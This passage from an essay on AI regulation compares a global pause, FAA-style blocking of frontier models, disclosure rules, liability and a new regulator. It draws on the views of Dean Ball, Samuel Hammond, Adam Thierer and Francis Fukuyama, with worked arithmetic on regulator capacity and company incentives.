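Ball replied that a global pause is practically impossible. To enforce one, governments would have to monitor the world's computing power and license who could buy large amounts of it, much as they control uranium. That would give them enormous power over private life. Wiblin answered that people who put the risk of losing control of AI at around 10%, as he does, have milder options, such as transparency rules and monitoring AI systems while they run.

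Governments could also delay only the most dangerous models. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which the government could block a frontier model that failed safety tests. This would need far less surveillance than a global pause. It would do less good if developers in other countries kept developing such models, or if institutions wasted the extra time. Anyone who believes courts and agencies are dangerously slow still has a reason to consider it.

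### Who benefits from the forecast

A prediction that public institutions will fail can help cause that failure. Suppose an office can close 100 cases a month and receives 90. If legislators decide that it has no future and cut its capacity by 15%, it can close only 85. Its backlog then grows by five cases a month, which seems to confirm the prediction.

Hammond wants a more capable state, so he is not asking for such cuts. Ball hopes for a much smaller federal government, closer to that of the 18th century, but only once AI can do most of its technical work. According to Ball, federal agencies under Trump cut staff first and could not spend the savings on AI to do some of the work, because AI came out of a separate technology budget. But a warning can also prompt reforms that prevent the failure, which is what Hammond hopes for.

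The forecast also suits AI companies that would rather not have a regulator. Ball himself now works for an AI company, OpenAI, as he announced in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Fathom, which he had advised, hoped to become a certifier under the bill it sponsored. These interests are a good reason to check his arguments carefully, but they don't make the arguments wrong, and his case for waiting predates his move to OpenAI by months.

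AI companies sometimes support regulation, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with the Illinois audit bill. Their support could be self-interested, because large companies can afford audits more easily than small rivals can. Hammond thinks the tests he supports would not keep competitors out, because they would cost little compared with a $100 million training run.

### Government control or a new regulator

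In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer attacks both Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to own half of the large AI companies and reported talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about the government taking shares in them. He argues that competition shows which ideas work, whereas a government that co-owned AI companies would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. This objection has little to do with obsolete institutions, because it would apply even to a fast and competent government. It also leaves room for regulation, since he prefers broad taxes and generally applicable rules to public ownership.

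The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has made the opposite case, for a new regulator, though about biotechnology. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that existing American agencies could not do the job because the Food and Drug Administration judged only whether products were safe and effective, and other controls covered only federally funded research. He wanted a new agency with a wider mandate and authority over private research. More recently, Fukuyama wrote in *Delegation and Destruction* that learning more about AI's future had made him better appreciate its dangers.

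Outdated agencies can be a reason to create a new one, as Fukuyama argued. Ball would answer that interest groups might capture the new agency and that it would be hard to abolish. A narrow mandate would reduce the risk of capture, but Fukuyama wanted a broad mandate so that the agency could consider more than safety and effectiveness.

### Rules that slow institutions can still enforce

Under disclosure rules, the government has to do little more than check that companies have published what the law requires. The disclosures also help researchers, journalists and courts. Companies may take more care over a plan that a judge could later read. But the rules don't stop a company from honestly disclosing a dangerous practice and continuing with it.

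Liability lets courts respond to harms that legislators did not foresee. Ball favors it for this uncertain period, although he expects a major case to take years and cost millions of dollars. It works poorly for disasters that would cost more than the company responsible is worth. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its model could help cause a pandemic that does $20 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points is worth $20 billion to society, but only $1 billion to the company's owners, who can't lose more than the company's value. They would refuse to spend $5 billion on it. Ball acknowledges that this is the standard argument for direct regulation.

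Direct regulation is manageable if it covers only a few large developers. Suppose an office has 50 reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and a thorough review takes 2,000 hours. The office can complete 40 reviews a year, enough for five companies that each release four major models.

If the office also had to approve 10,000 products built on those models, it would need about 12,500 reviewers. Even if AI cut the time for each review by 90%, the office would still need 1,250. If Hammond and Ball are right about how slowly public institutions adapt, case-by-case approval at that volume is the kind of regulation least likely to work.
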